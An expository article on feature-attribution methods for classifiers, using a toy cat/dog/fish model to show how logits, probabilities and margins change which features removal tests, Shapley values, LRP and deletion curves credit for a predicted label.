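# What a classifier's predicted label implies about the features in its input

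## What a classifier outputs and what an explanation infers from it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, film reviews into positive and negative, or loan applications into good and bad risks. Most classifiers in use today learned to do this from examples, and what they learned is stored in thousands or billions of numbers. Nobody can tell why a photograph was labelled "cat" just by reading those numbers, so researchers have developed explanation methods, which point to the parts of an input that the result depended on.

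Many of these methods start from the class the model chose. The rough reasoning is that if the model chose "cat", cat features must be the strongest thing in the picture, so finding and removing them should lower the cat score. This reasoning depends on several assumptions that often go unstated, and knowing exactly what a classifier computes helps identify them.

### A small classifier

A feature is any part of the input that one can single out: a pixel, a patch of an image, a word, a column in a table. Take a classifier with only three of them, fur, whiskers and collar, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. It has three classes, and for each class it computes a raw score, which the field calls a logit:

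- cat = 4 × fur + 2 × whiskers
- dog = 4 × fur + collar
- fish = 0.5

A feature supports a class if its presence raises the model's score for that class. If the score is the logit, fur supports cat and dog equally, whiskers support only cat, and the collar supports only dog. No feature supports fish, whose logit is 0.5 regardless of which features are present.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so many classifiers pass them through a formula called the softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With all three features present the logits are 6, 5 and 0.5, and

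P(cat) = e^6 / (e^6 + e^5 + e^0.5) = 403.4 / 553.5 ≈ 0.73

People usually read the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so that class also has the highest logit. Adding 100 to all three logits changes none of the probabilities, because a factor of e^100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between the predicted class's logit and a rival's is called the margin. Here cat leads dog by a margin of 1.

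Now remove the features one at a time, by setting each to 0.

| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fish logit | Cat probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | cat |
| Fur removed | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | cat |
| Whiskers removed | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | dog |
| Collar removed | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | cat |
| Blank (nothing present) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | fish |

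Removing the fur cuts the cat logit by two-thirds, but the cat probability only falls from 0.73 to 0.63. The dog logit falls by the same number of points, so cat keeps its lead over dog. The probability that cat loses goes to fish, whose logit stays at 0.5 and matters more once the other two have shrunk. Removing the whiskers lowers the cat logit by half as many points as removing the fur, yet it changes the label to dog. Removing the collar leaves the cat logit unchanged and raises the cat probability, because the collar was adding to the dog logit.

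In the last row, the model labels a blank input fish, with probability 0.45, although no fish feature exists. The 0.5 is a bias, a constant that belongs to the class and doesn't depend on the input. Real classifiers have biases too. *VisionLogic* (2025), an explanation method for image classifiers, starts with all the class biases and then adds the contributions of the features that feed the model's last layer, largest first, until the running total reproduces the predicted label. The explanation must include at least one feature, even when the biases alone would produce the label. For the blank input, it would have to include a feature that contributes nothing.

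### The label is the model's own

Explanations of this kind concern the label the model gave, whether or not it is true. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) say in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that their notion of explanation relates only to the label from the prediction algorithm, and that it applies even where the algorithm makes many errors. In one demonstration, they used a classifier of handwritten twos and eights whose training "twos" included a dash by mistake. Their method still showed which strokes to add to the dash, and which to remove, to move it towards the eights. To explain a class, *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) likewise collects up to 60 images that the model assigns to that class and deliberately ignores what the images actually show.

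If someone photographs a cat wearing a collar and its whiskers are out of frame, the toy classifier labels the photo "dog". An explanation of this output has to show why the label was "dog". Pointing out how much the animal resembles a cat would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain the label.

### Attribution, and the output it divides up

An attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to a chosen output of the model. Covert and Lee's university lectures *Feature importance explanations* (2022) distinguish attribution from feature selection, which picks out a subset of important features without scoring each one. The simplest attribution method, occlusion, runs the model on the full input, runs it again with one feature set to zero, and scores that feature by the difference between the two outputs. Scoring d features this way takes d + 1 runs. Other methods use derivatives,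 which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, or average over many combinations of present and absent features.

All of them need somebody to decide which output to explain. In the toy classifier the decision makes a great deal of difference. Occlusion gives these scores for the input with all three features:

| Output to explain | Fur | Whiskers | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
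| Cat logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat probability | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Margin of cat over dog | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Fur is the top feature for the logit, a distant second for the probability, and irrelevant to the margin over dog. Each row is correct, but each explains a different output. If a heatmap is published without naming the output it explains, readers can't tell which row it matches.

Researchers have not settled on which output to explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, take the logit of the target class as the default for models with several classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) presents the choice as whether to treat the logits as the real output and the probabilities as a convenient way to display them, or the probabilities as the real output and the logits as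 an intermediate step. It favours the probabilities, partly because a feature's whole effect on a class then passes through a single number rather than a combination of all the class scores.

A good argument for that view is that removing a feature can lower a class's logit while raising its probability. Suppose someone adds 3 × collar to all three logits of the toy classifier. Every input keeps exactly the same probabilities, but the collar now gets a score of 3 for the cat logit, more than the whiskers do. Removing the collar lowers that logit from 9 to 6, while the cat probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

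In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered a real image classifier, VGG19, by adding the same quantity to every logit. This quantity was ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of the network's last pooling layer. The model's output probabilities stayed the same. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses derivatives, shifted to the top-left corner of the picture when computed from logits, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from probabilities did not move. The test used only a handful of pictures and a deliberate alteration made with full access to the network, so it shows that logit heatmaps can go wrong in this way, but not how often they do.

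The underlying problem also occurs without sabotage. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that the raw logit of a target word in the language model GPT-2 is around −100, so a method that divides up that number mostly divides up an arbitrary offset. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary first.

An attribution also needs a definition of an "absent" feature. Setting a feature to 0 compares the input with a blank. Comparing the input with an ordinary furry animal instead gives fur no credit, because both have it. Sarpong and Commey treat this as normal in the field, since every attribution is relative to a reference that somebody chose, and they want authors to report the choice.

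### The usual inference in three steps

With these terms the common-sense reasoning becomes easier to examine. It has three steps:

1. The predicted label shows which class has the most support in the input.
2. An attribution method finds the features that carry this support.
3. Removing those features lowers the score of the class, and the fall confirms that the method found the right ones.

For the full input, where features contribute 6 to cat and 5 to dog, we can correctly infer from the label which class the features support most. This inference fails for the blank input, where the label comes from a bias. This matters for removal tests because they make inputs increasingly blank by design, so the biases gain influence as the test goes on.

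A search for the features that support a label usually covers only those that are present, but absent features can matter just as much. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Baehrens and colleagues found twos whose line formed part of an eight from the same data, and they concluded that the classifier had chosen "two" because the remaining strokes were missing. To test that, one has to add the strokes, rather than remove something, and see whether the label changes.

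The removal step is the most intuitive. Covert and Lee compare it to finding out how a doctor reached a diagnosis by covering parts of the scan, since the diagnosis should change when an important region is hidden. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same idea as a rule, that removing the feature with the highest attribution should significantly decrease the score of the class in question. Researchers use this rule to evaluate attribution methods. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews such tests and describes a common version, which modifies the top-scoring k per cent of features in each input and averages the drop in the probability of the predicted label. Attribution methods that produce a larger drop are rated better.

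The test measures probability. An attribution computed from logits would correctly rank fur first in the toy example but do badly on the test, because removing fur lowers the probability of cat by 0.10 and removing whiskers lowers it by 0.46.

The doctor analogy is also misleading because a doctor knows that a piece of card covers part of the scan and can allow for it. An ordinary classifier receives a zero or a grey square for the covered part and computes with it as with any other value.

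### Where the logic gives way

The removal test is based on the assumption that if a feature supports the class, removing it lowers the score. Experimenters then observe a lower score and conclude that the feature supported the class. This conclusion relies on the converse of the assumption, which does not follow from it, because something else may have lowered the score.

For example, suppose the toy classifier receives a picture with fur and whiskers but no collar, and gives a cat probability of 0.88. The wall behind the animal does not affect this probability, because it appears in none of the three formulas. To test whether the wall matters, a researcher paints over it with a dark band. The band passes under the animal's chin and the model detects a collar, so the cat probability drops to 0.73. Judging by the drop alone, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the wall supported "cat".

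Removing part of an image can lower a classifier's score simply because the altered image is unlike those the classifier was trained on, which don't normally have parts missing. Sarpong and Commey give this as a standing objection to removal tests, since the drop may reveal little about how important the removed part was.

The same conditional implies that a feature doesn't support the label if removing it leaves the score unchanged. But the conditional is false whenever another feature can substitute for the missing one. For example, the toy classifier could be changed so that the cat logit is 6 if the animal has fur, whiskers or both, and 0 otherwise. For an animal with both, removing either feature alone leaves the logit at 6, while removing both lowers it to 0. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives each feature a score of zero, although together they account for the entire logit.

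The inference holds by definition if "support" means that a feature raises the score in this particular input with everything else left in place, because a perfectly clean removal measures exactly that. But under this definition, neither fur nor whiskers supports "cat" in the altered classifier, and nothing else does either, so the label has no support. Most people who ask why a model answered "cat" would not accept that. They want support to include what a feature would do if its partner were missing, which a single removal does not measure.

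*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs this situation in actual networks. It optimises two artificial patterns together so that the network's output is the same with either pattern alone as with both. Removing just one therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though the two contribute equally and a sound attribution ought to split the credit between them.

Outside such constructions, it is much harder to tell why a score did not change. Ju and colleagues trained a language model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exercises, each with a document, a question and several answer options. The model got 65.7% right. When they blanked out every question, it kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, mostly with a drop of less than 0.1 in probability. A person could hardly work that way, and Ju and colleagues reasonably conclude that human judgements of what matters are a poor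 guide to what a model relies on. But the unchanged answers don't show whether the model used the questions when it had them. It may have ignored them, or the document and options may have been enough to make up for their loss.

Newer work on the internals of language models gives similar evidence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied internal features of GPT-2 Small, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model, rather than words of the input. They made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, attribution scores identified the internal features that had changed with fair accuracy, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, accuracy fell to 0.52.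 The deletion still usually had its effect, since the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to detect, and they warn against taking a null result from ablation (switching a feature off) as evidence that no feature carries the effect. They tested one small model on one task, and their explanation is a conjecture, but the warning does not depend on that explanation.

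Four assumptions have to hold before a removal test can bear the weight that people put on it:

- The replacement is neutral, meaning that whatever fills the gap brings no evidence of its own and does not make the input strange to the model; *Trustworthy Machine Learning* cautions that even plain grey can carry information.
- There are no substitutes, so no remaining feature can do the work of the one that has gone.
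- There is no leakage, so the pattern of the removal does not itself give the class away, as a cat-shaped hole in a photograph would and as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports of deletion masks in earlier research.
- The scores depend on the class, so that an attribution for "cat" differs from one for "dog" on the same picture, which Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found not to be true of many widely used heatmap methods.

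### Four views of what the label implies

Even a flawless removal test would not settle what the label alone implies about class prominence. This is a working term for how strongly the features that count toward a class are present in an input, as the model weighs them. Researchers hold, or at least work from, four views on this question.

The simplest inference from a predicted label is that the input supports that class more than any other. The natural way to check this is to remove features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and evaluators often use deletion curves, which track the class score as features are removed in order of attribution.

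Another view treats the label as the result of a comparison between classes, so a feature explains the label only if it favours the predicted class over the others. Whiskers, unlike fur, would help explain why a classifier chose "cat" over "dog". *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplements a method of this type and concludes that working back from the softmax output, rather than the logits, explains why the model chose one class over the others.

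Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic infer from the label only that the input contains a sufficient set of features, meaning features that guarantee the label whatever values the others take. In the original toy classifier, whiskers alone are sufficient. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the class but not the model's confidence in it.

The most sceptical view is that the label does not determine which features the model used. Baehrens and colleagues observed that one version of their method, which used only a classifier's labels, would give exactly the same explanation for any two classifiers that labelled every input identically. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared feature attributions between models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the attributions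 differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5.

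## The view that the label names the class with the most support in the input

On the simplest view, a predicted label implies that features in the input supported that class more strongly than other features supported any other class. To explain the label, one finds the features that supported it most. This requires only the predicted class's score and a way to remove features from the input, so one doesn't need to know the true class or which class came second.

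*Explaining by Removing* connects this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause by comparing two situations that differ in only one respect and have different outcomes. People reason similarly about a fatal car crash when they ask whether the driver would have got home safely by another route. They can't rerun the crash to find out, but a researcher can rerun a classifier on the same input with one feature removed, as often as necessary, while everything else stays the same.

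The view also keeps human expectations out of the explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. Evaluators who compare the explanation with a hand-drawn box around the car will count the road as a mistake, but if they remove the road and measure the drop in the "car" score, they will see that the classifier used it.

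### From table columns to image patches

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, start from Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies the overall frequency of a class by one factor per feature. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each feature has its own contribution. Their example is an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The overall survival rate is 32%, and her predicted chance of survival is 67%. Being female raises her chance, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly. In log odds, the two percentages are −0.75 and 0.71, so being female must contribute more than the difference of 1.46 to offset the other two features.

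Most classifiers' predictions can't be separated so easily into contributions from each feature. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a method for any classifier. It varies one feature, averages the resulting predictions, and credits the feature with the difference between the original prediction and that average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that this method gives neither value any credit in the logical expression "1 OR 1", just as removing one feature at a time gave no credit to fur or whiskers when either was enough for "cat".

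Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution considers every subset of features. With both values unknown, the expression is 1 in three cases out of four, so the expected result is 3/4. Learning either value raises the expected result to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each value adds 1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1/8. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The contributions always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the expected prediction with nothing known. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice the method samples random orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually explain the predicted class, but they could equally have explained "did not survive" for the Titanic passenger.

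Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied removal to photographs by moving a grey square across an image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the label became "tennis ball".

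They also recorded which pattern detector in the network's fifth layer responded most strongly to each picture. For a photograph of a car, the strongest detector picked out text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest detector picked out faces, while the probability depended on a dog. The examples come from only three pictures, but they show that a feature can produce the strongest response inside a network without having the largest effect on the class probability. For the view to be plausible, "most support" has to mean the largest effect on the class score.

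### Three choices behind 26 methods

Many later methods are variations on this experiment. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, describe all 26 methods in their framework by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

| Method | How it removes a feature | Output it watches | How it summarises influence |
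|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | Prediction for one input | Effect of removing that feature alone |
| LIME (for images) | Sets it to a default such as grey | Prediction for one input | Weight in a simple additive model fitted to many masked inputs |
| SHAP | Averages over values found in the data | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
| RISE | Sets it to zero | Prediction for one input | Average score when the feature is visible |
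| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | Averages over all possible values equally | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

For a classifier with several classes, "prediction" usually means the output for one chosen class, as a probability or on another scale such as log odds. Some of the 26 methods use the model's error instead, and calculating it requires the true label.

The toy classifier shows how much the third choice matters. The input has fur, whiskers and collar, and features are removed by setting them to 0. For the cat logit, occlusion and Shapley values both give fur 4, whiskers 2 and collar 0, and so does LIME if its fit doesn't penalise large weights. RISE, with each feature visible half the time, ranks the features in the same order but gives them 5, 4 and 3. Its scores include the average logit over all the masks, which is 3, so even the collar gets a positive score.

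For the cat probability, the summaries no longer agree exactly. Occlusion gave 0.10, 0.46 and −0.15. The Shapley values are 0.14, 0.45 and −0.13, and they add up to 0.45, the difference in cat probability between the full input and the blank one.

Covert and colleagues also say that a feature counts as removed only if the result does not depend on the value that was taken out. Two popular techniques fail this requirement. Blurring an image leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. The version of LIME for tabular data replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still carries information about the original.

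*Explaining by Removing* gives the best theoretical argument for the view. Suppose a method replaces the removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones, and averages the model's output over those values. If the model is also as accurate as the data allow, this average is the true probability of the class given the remaining features. Removing a feature then measures how much information it carries about the class. Real models are rarely that accurate. The paper also acknowledges that a feature can look important under this kind of removal even if the model doesn't use it, if it is correlated with a feature the model does use.

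### Gradients and propagation as stand-ins

Removing features one by one is slow for images and long texts. Derivatives for all the features come from a single backward pass through the network. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) sets out the approximation behind gradient heatmaps. Close to a given image, the score of class c behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels,

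S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

where w holds the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. If this were exact, setting pixel i to zero would lower the score by w_i × I_i. A basic gradient heatmap shows only the size of w_i.

In the toy classifier, the derivative of the cat logit with respect to fur is 4 whether or not the animal has fur, but removing fur lowers the logit by 4 if the animal has fur and by 0 if it doesn't. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction, explaining that derivatives show what change would make an image more or less car-like, rather than what in the image supports the label "car". Derivatives also describe tiny changes, so where a score has levelled off, the derivative is close to zero even if removing the feature entirely would lower the score.

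Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the class score at the output and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. In the exact form of the method, the pixels' shares add up to the class score. Some versions allow negative shares, so the heatmap can show evidence against the class. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks without biases that use ReLU units (which pass on positive signals and block negative ones), one form of LRP reduces to the derivative times the input.

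In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the attributions from such methods match the effect of removing each word. They took versions of the language model BERT trained to classify the sentiment of text, masked each word in turn, and compared the change in the predicted class's logit with the word's attribution. On the SST dataset, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, a version of LRP, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, a newer version. It was −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference input to the real one. On the longer IMDB reviews, no method exceeded 0.26.

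They trace part of the gap to how LRP handles multiplication. Suppose a model computes x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, giving 24. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so removal credits each input with 24. LRP instead splits the 24 equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they get 12, 6 and 6. LRP's explanation therefore depends on the order of multiplication, even though the function and its derivatives are the same.

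You et al. also tested the rankings by removing words cumulatively, starting with the top-ranked. On SST, the AttnLRP ranking lowered the prediction furthest, scoring 0.05 on a measure where lower is better. CP-LRP scored 0.22, and the ranking from one-at-a-time removal scored 0.33. Part of the reason may be that removing words one at a time gives no credit to words that can substitute for each other.

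### Deletion and insertion curves

Cumulative removal is the standard way to test an attribution. Samek and colleagues set out the procedure for images:

1. Compute a heatmap for the predicted label and rank the image's regions, each 9 by 9 pixels, from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the top region with random colour values and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until 100 regions (15.7% of the image) have gone.
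4. Average the drop in score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With L steps, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements,

AOPC = average over images of [1/(L+1)] × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed from k = 0 to L.

A large value means the score fell early, so the heatmap ranked the right regions first. The test needs no true labels, because the heatmap and the score are both for the class the model predicted.

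On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP had the largest AOPC, followed by deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back onto the pixels. Gradient heatmaps came last, and on one dataset they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the images in that dataset differed from the classifier's training images, so the gradients were computed in a region of input space where the model had not learned much.

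The random colours are meant to ensure that a region counts as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. The choice of colour also matters for absent features, such as the missing strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 that help distinguish it from an 8. Random noise disturbs that empty space, but painting it black would change nothing because the background is already black.

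With the toy classifier one can follow the whole test by hand. These are the cat probabilities for two removal orders:

| Removal order | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers, fur, collar | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Fur, whiskers, collar | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The order that puts whiskers first has the higher AOPC. If the test records the cat logit instead, the order that puts fur first has the higher AOPC, at 4 compared with 3.5.

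Petsiuk and colleagues instead measure the area under the probability curve, which they call the deletion metric. A smaller area is better. They pair it with an insertion metric, which starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance. A good ranking makes the probability rise early. In the toy example, if whiskers come first, the cat probability rises from 0.27 to 0.74, then to 0.88 with fur, and falls to 0.73 with the collar. If fur comes first, the first step only reaches 0.49.

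Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval region inserted into a plain canvas has sharp edges that can make it look like a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour because a good classifier can infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring has little effect.

The German research centre DFKI's online catalogue of evaluation metrics lists dozens of works from 2015 to 2024 that use tests of this kind. These tests check whether the top features are necessary for the score when they remove those features first, and whether the top features are sufficient when they remove the bottom ones first. Deleting from the top is equivalent to inserting from the bottom only if both use the same replacement for removed features, since both then pass through the same partial inputs in opposite directions.

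*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts at the real image and tests the model close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary input far from that image. It also finds that concentrated heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones score better on insertion, so a method's rank depends partly on how spread out its heatmaps are.

Both tests rank the features once, on the intact input, even though removing one feature can change how much the others matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit in its formal account of AOPC that the original ranking determines every step, whatever the model's later responses.

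### Searching for a removal that changes the label

SEDC, short for Search for EviDence Counterfactual, re-evaluates the remaining features after each removal. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed it for text, where it looks for words without which a document would get a different label. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, adapted it to images. They define an explanation as a set of image segments with two properties: removing the whole set changes the label, and removing only part of it does not. The search goes as follows:

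1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Replace each segment on its own, for example with the image's average colour. If any replacement changes the label, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the set whose removal lowered the predicted class's score most, and try adding each of the other segments to it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the label changes. If several sets change it at once, keep the one with the largest drop in score.

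One photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments, and the search found that replacing two of them near the nose changed the model's label to "French bulldog". Vermeire and Martens observe that the two breeds have similar eyes, which a person might have pointed to instead.

For the toy input the search ends at step 2 with "whiskers" as the explanation, because no other single removal changes the label.

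The search is heuristic, so it can return a set with an unnecessary segment. Vermeire and Martens checked 100 cat images and found that a smaller subset would have sufficed in two of them. The check took too long for two others. Even a set with no unnecessary segments may not be the smallest possible, because a smaller set elsewhere in the image might also change the label.

They also gave LIME and SHAP the same number of segments that SEDC had needed for each image. Removing the top segments changed the label for 48.7% of images with LIME and 61.9% with SHAP. SEDC scores 100% by construction, so comparing it with the other two is unfair. Still, the segments that LIME and SHAP ranked as the strongest support were often not the ones the label depended on. Some of this is noise, since repeated runs of LIME and SHAP on the same image picked partly different segments.

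A variant of SEDC removes segments until the model predicts a chosen class, and its failures lend the view some support. Vermeire and Martens applied it to 2,121 misclassified images, with the correct class as the target, and it succeeded within 15 seconds for 86% of them. The failures included 63 photographs of a computer mouse that the model had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". Each photograph contained both objects and the label named the larger one, so the method had to remove a lot of evidence for that object.

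### Explaining a class from the images that receive its label

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* applies the same view to a whole class. It extracts six features that support class A from the images that the model labels A, whether or not those labels are correct. It records the activity at a hidden layer, discards the positions that contribute negatively to A's logit, and weights the rest by how much they contribute to it. It then uses a standard factorisation to reduce this activity to six recurring patterns, and illustrates each pattern with the image crop that matches it best.

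To test the result, the researchers stacked the six crops into one picture and gave it to the model. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labelled the stacked picture A for 94.1% of the 1,000 classes. Crops from images already labelled A might pass this test too easily, so the researchers repeated it with crops taken only from images with other labels. ResNet50 still labelled the stacked picture A for 71.0% of classes. For example, it gave the label "basketball" to a stack of crops from pictures it had labelled "balloon", "racket", "volleyball", "wooden spoon" and "rugby ball".

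This is good evidence that the six features together can produce the label, but not that each is needed. The result also depends on the layer, since the two figures fall to 56.3% and 30.0% with features from an earlier layer.

In one failure, the stacked picture for "Alaskan Malamute" received a probability of only 0.14 for that class, against 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian husky". The method had found features that support "Malamute", but they were features of sled dogs in general.

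### When the view is exactly right

For some classifiers the features with the most support are exactly the ones that removal picks out. Write the logit of class c as a bias plus one term per feature:

z_c = b_c + s_c1(x₁) + s_c2(x₂) + … + s_cd(x_d)

Three conditions are enough:

- The logits really do add up like this, so that a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present.
- The replacement is neutral, meaning that it contributes zero to the logit of every class.
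- No rival shares the features that support the predicted class, so those features contribute zero to every other logit.

By the first two conditions, removing feature i lowers the predicted class's logit by exactly s_ci(x_i). By the third, all the other logits stay where they are, so the margin over every rival falls by the same amount. The probability of class c is

P(c) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(z_k − z_c)), summed over the rivals k,

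and it falls further the more z_c falls. Logit, margin and probability therefore all rank the supporting features in the same order, and a deletion test confirms that order. For the label itself to name the class with the most support, the biases must also be equal. Otherwise a class can win without any support, as fish did on the blank input.

The toy classifier satisfies the first two conditions because its logits are sums and a 0 adds nothing to any of them. It fails the third because fur adds 4 to both the cat logit and the dog logit.

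If fur counted only toward cat, the full input would have a cat probability of 0.99. Removing the whiskers would lower it to 0.93 and removing the fur would lower it to 0.63, so fur would be the top feature by every measure. In the original classifier, removing the fur still lowers the cat probability to 0.63, but only from 0.73, because fur also supports dog.

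## The view that the label reports a comparison between classes

Fur supports "cat" and "dog" equally, so it can't explain why the model predicted "cat" rather than "dog". The comparison view applies this reasoning to every feature, because the label "cat" means only that cat scored higher than every other class.

On this view, a label implies that a class has more support than the other classes, but very little about how much support it has in absolute terms. If the toy classifier receives a picture with only whiskers, the logits are 2 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.5 for fish, and the label is "cat". If all three features are present, the logits are 6 for cat and 5 for dog, and the label is again "cat". Dog has more support in the second picture than cat has in the first, even though neither picture is labelled "dog".

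The margin measures this directly. Subtracting each rival's formula from the formula for cat gives:

- cat over dog = 2 × whiskers − collar
- cat over fish = 4 × fur + 2 × whiskers − 0.5

| Contribution | Cat over dog | Cat over fish |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 | +4 |
| Whiskers | +2 | +2 |
| Collar | −1 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total margin | 1 | 5.5 |

The collar counts against cat in the comparison with dog, although it doesn't appear in the formula for cat. An explanation of the cat logit alone can't show this, even if it allows negative scores. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative scores that many heatmap methods discard. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, their map for "tusker" marks the elephant as supporting the class and the zebra as suppressing it, and the map for "zebra" does the reverse. But they compute each map from the logit of one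 class, so a patch gets a negative score only if it lowers that logit. The collar doesn't affect the cat logit, so it would get a score of zero.

### Weight of evidence

Softmax makes the ratio of two class probabilities equal to e raised to the power of the margin. With a margin of 1, the model gives cat about 2.7 times the probability of dog. The margin is the logarithm of these odds. Statisticians split log odds into the log odds before seeing the evidence and the change due to the evidence, which they call the weight of evidence. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and I. J. Good later popularised it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain classifiers.

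For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the definition is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

The weight of evidence is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among patients without it, the weight is log 2, or about 0.69, however common flu is. But the probability that a patient with a fever has flu does depend on how common flu is. If one patient in eleven has flu, the odds are 1 to 10 before the doctor takes a temperature and 2 to 10 after finding a fever, so the chance of flu rises from 9% to 17%.

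To compare two named hypotheses, such as flu and a cold, one replaces "not h" with the rival h′. Bayes' rule then gives

log [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = log [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ].

The left-hand side is the log odds after seeing the evidence, which for a softmax classifier is the margin. The first term on the right is the prior log odds, and the second is the weight of evidence for h against h′. So the margin equals the weight of evidence only if both classes were equally likely to begin with.

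The predicted label can therefore differ from the class that the features favour. Suppose the toy classifier's probabilities are accurate for a collection with three cats for every dog. The prior log odds are log 3, or 1.10, and the margin for the full input is 1, so the weight of evidence is −0.10. The features slightly favour dog, but the classifier labels the animal "cat" because cats are more common in the collection. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) accordingly restricts the rule "choose the class with the most total evidence" to cases where all classes have the same prior probability.

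Dividing the total weight of evidence among the features requires more assumptions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues work this out for logistic regression, a two-class model whose log odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. The total is those log odds minus the prior log odds. But the model doesn't specify how likely each feature is within each class, so its coefficients don't determine how much evidence each feature provides. The simplest way to equate a feature's term in the sum with its own weight of evidence is to assume that the features are independent within each class and that the bias equals the prior log odds. Naive Bayes already assumes this independence, so its evidence adds up feature by feature. When features are dependent, each one's weight must account for the features before it, so the weights can change with the order.

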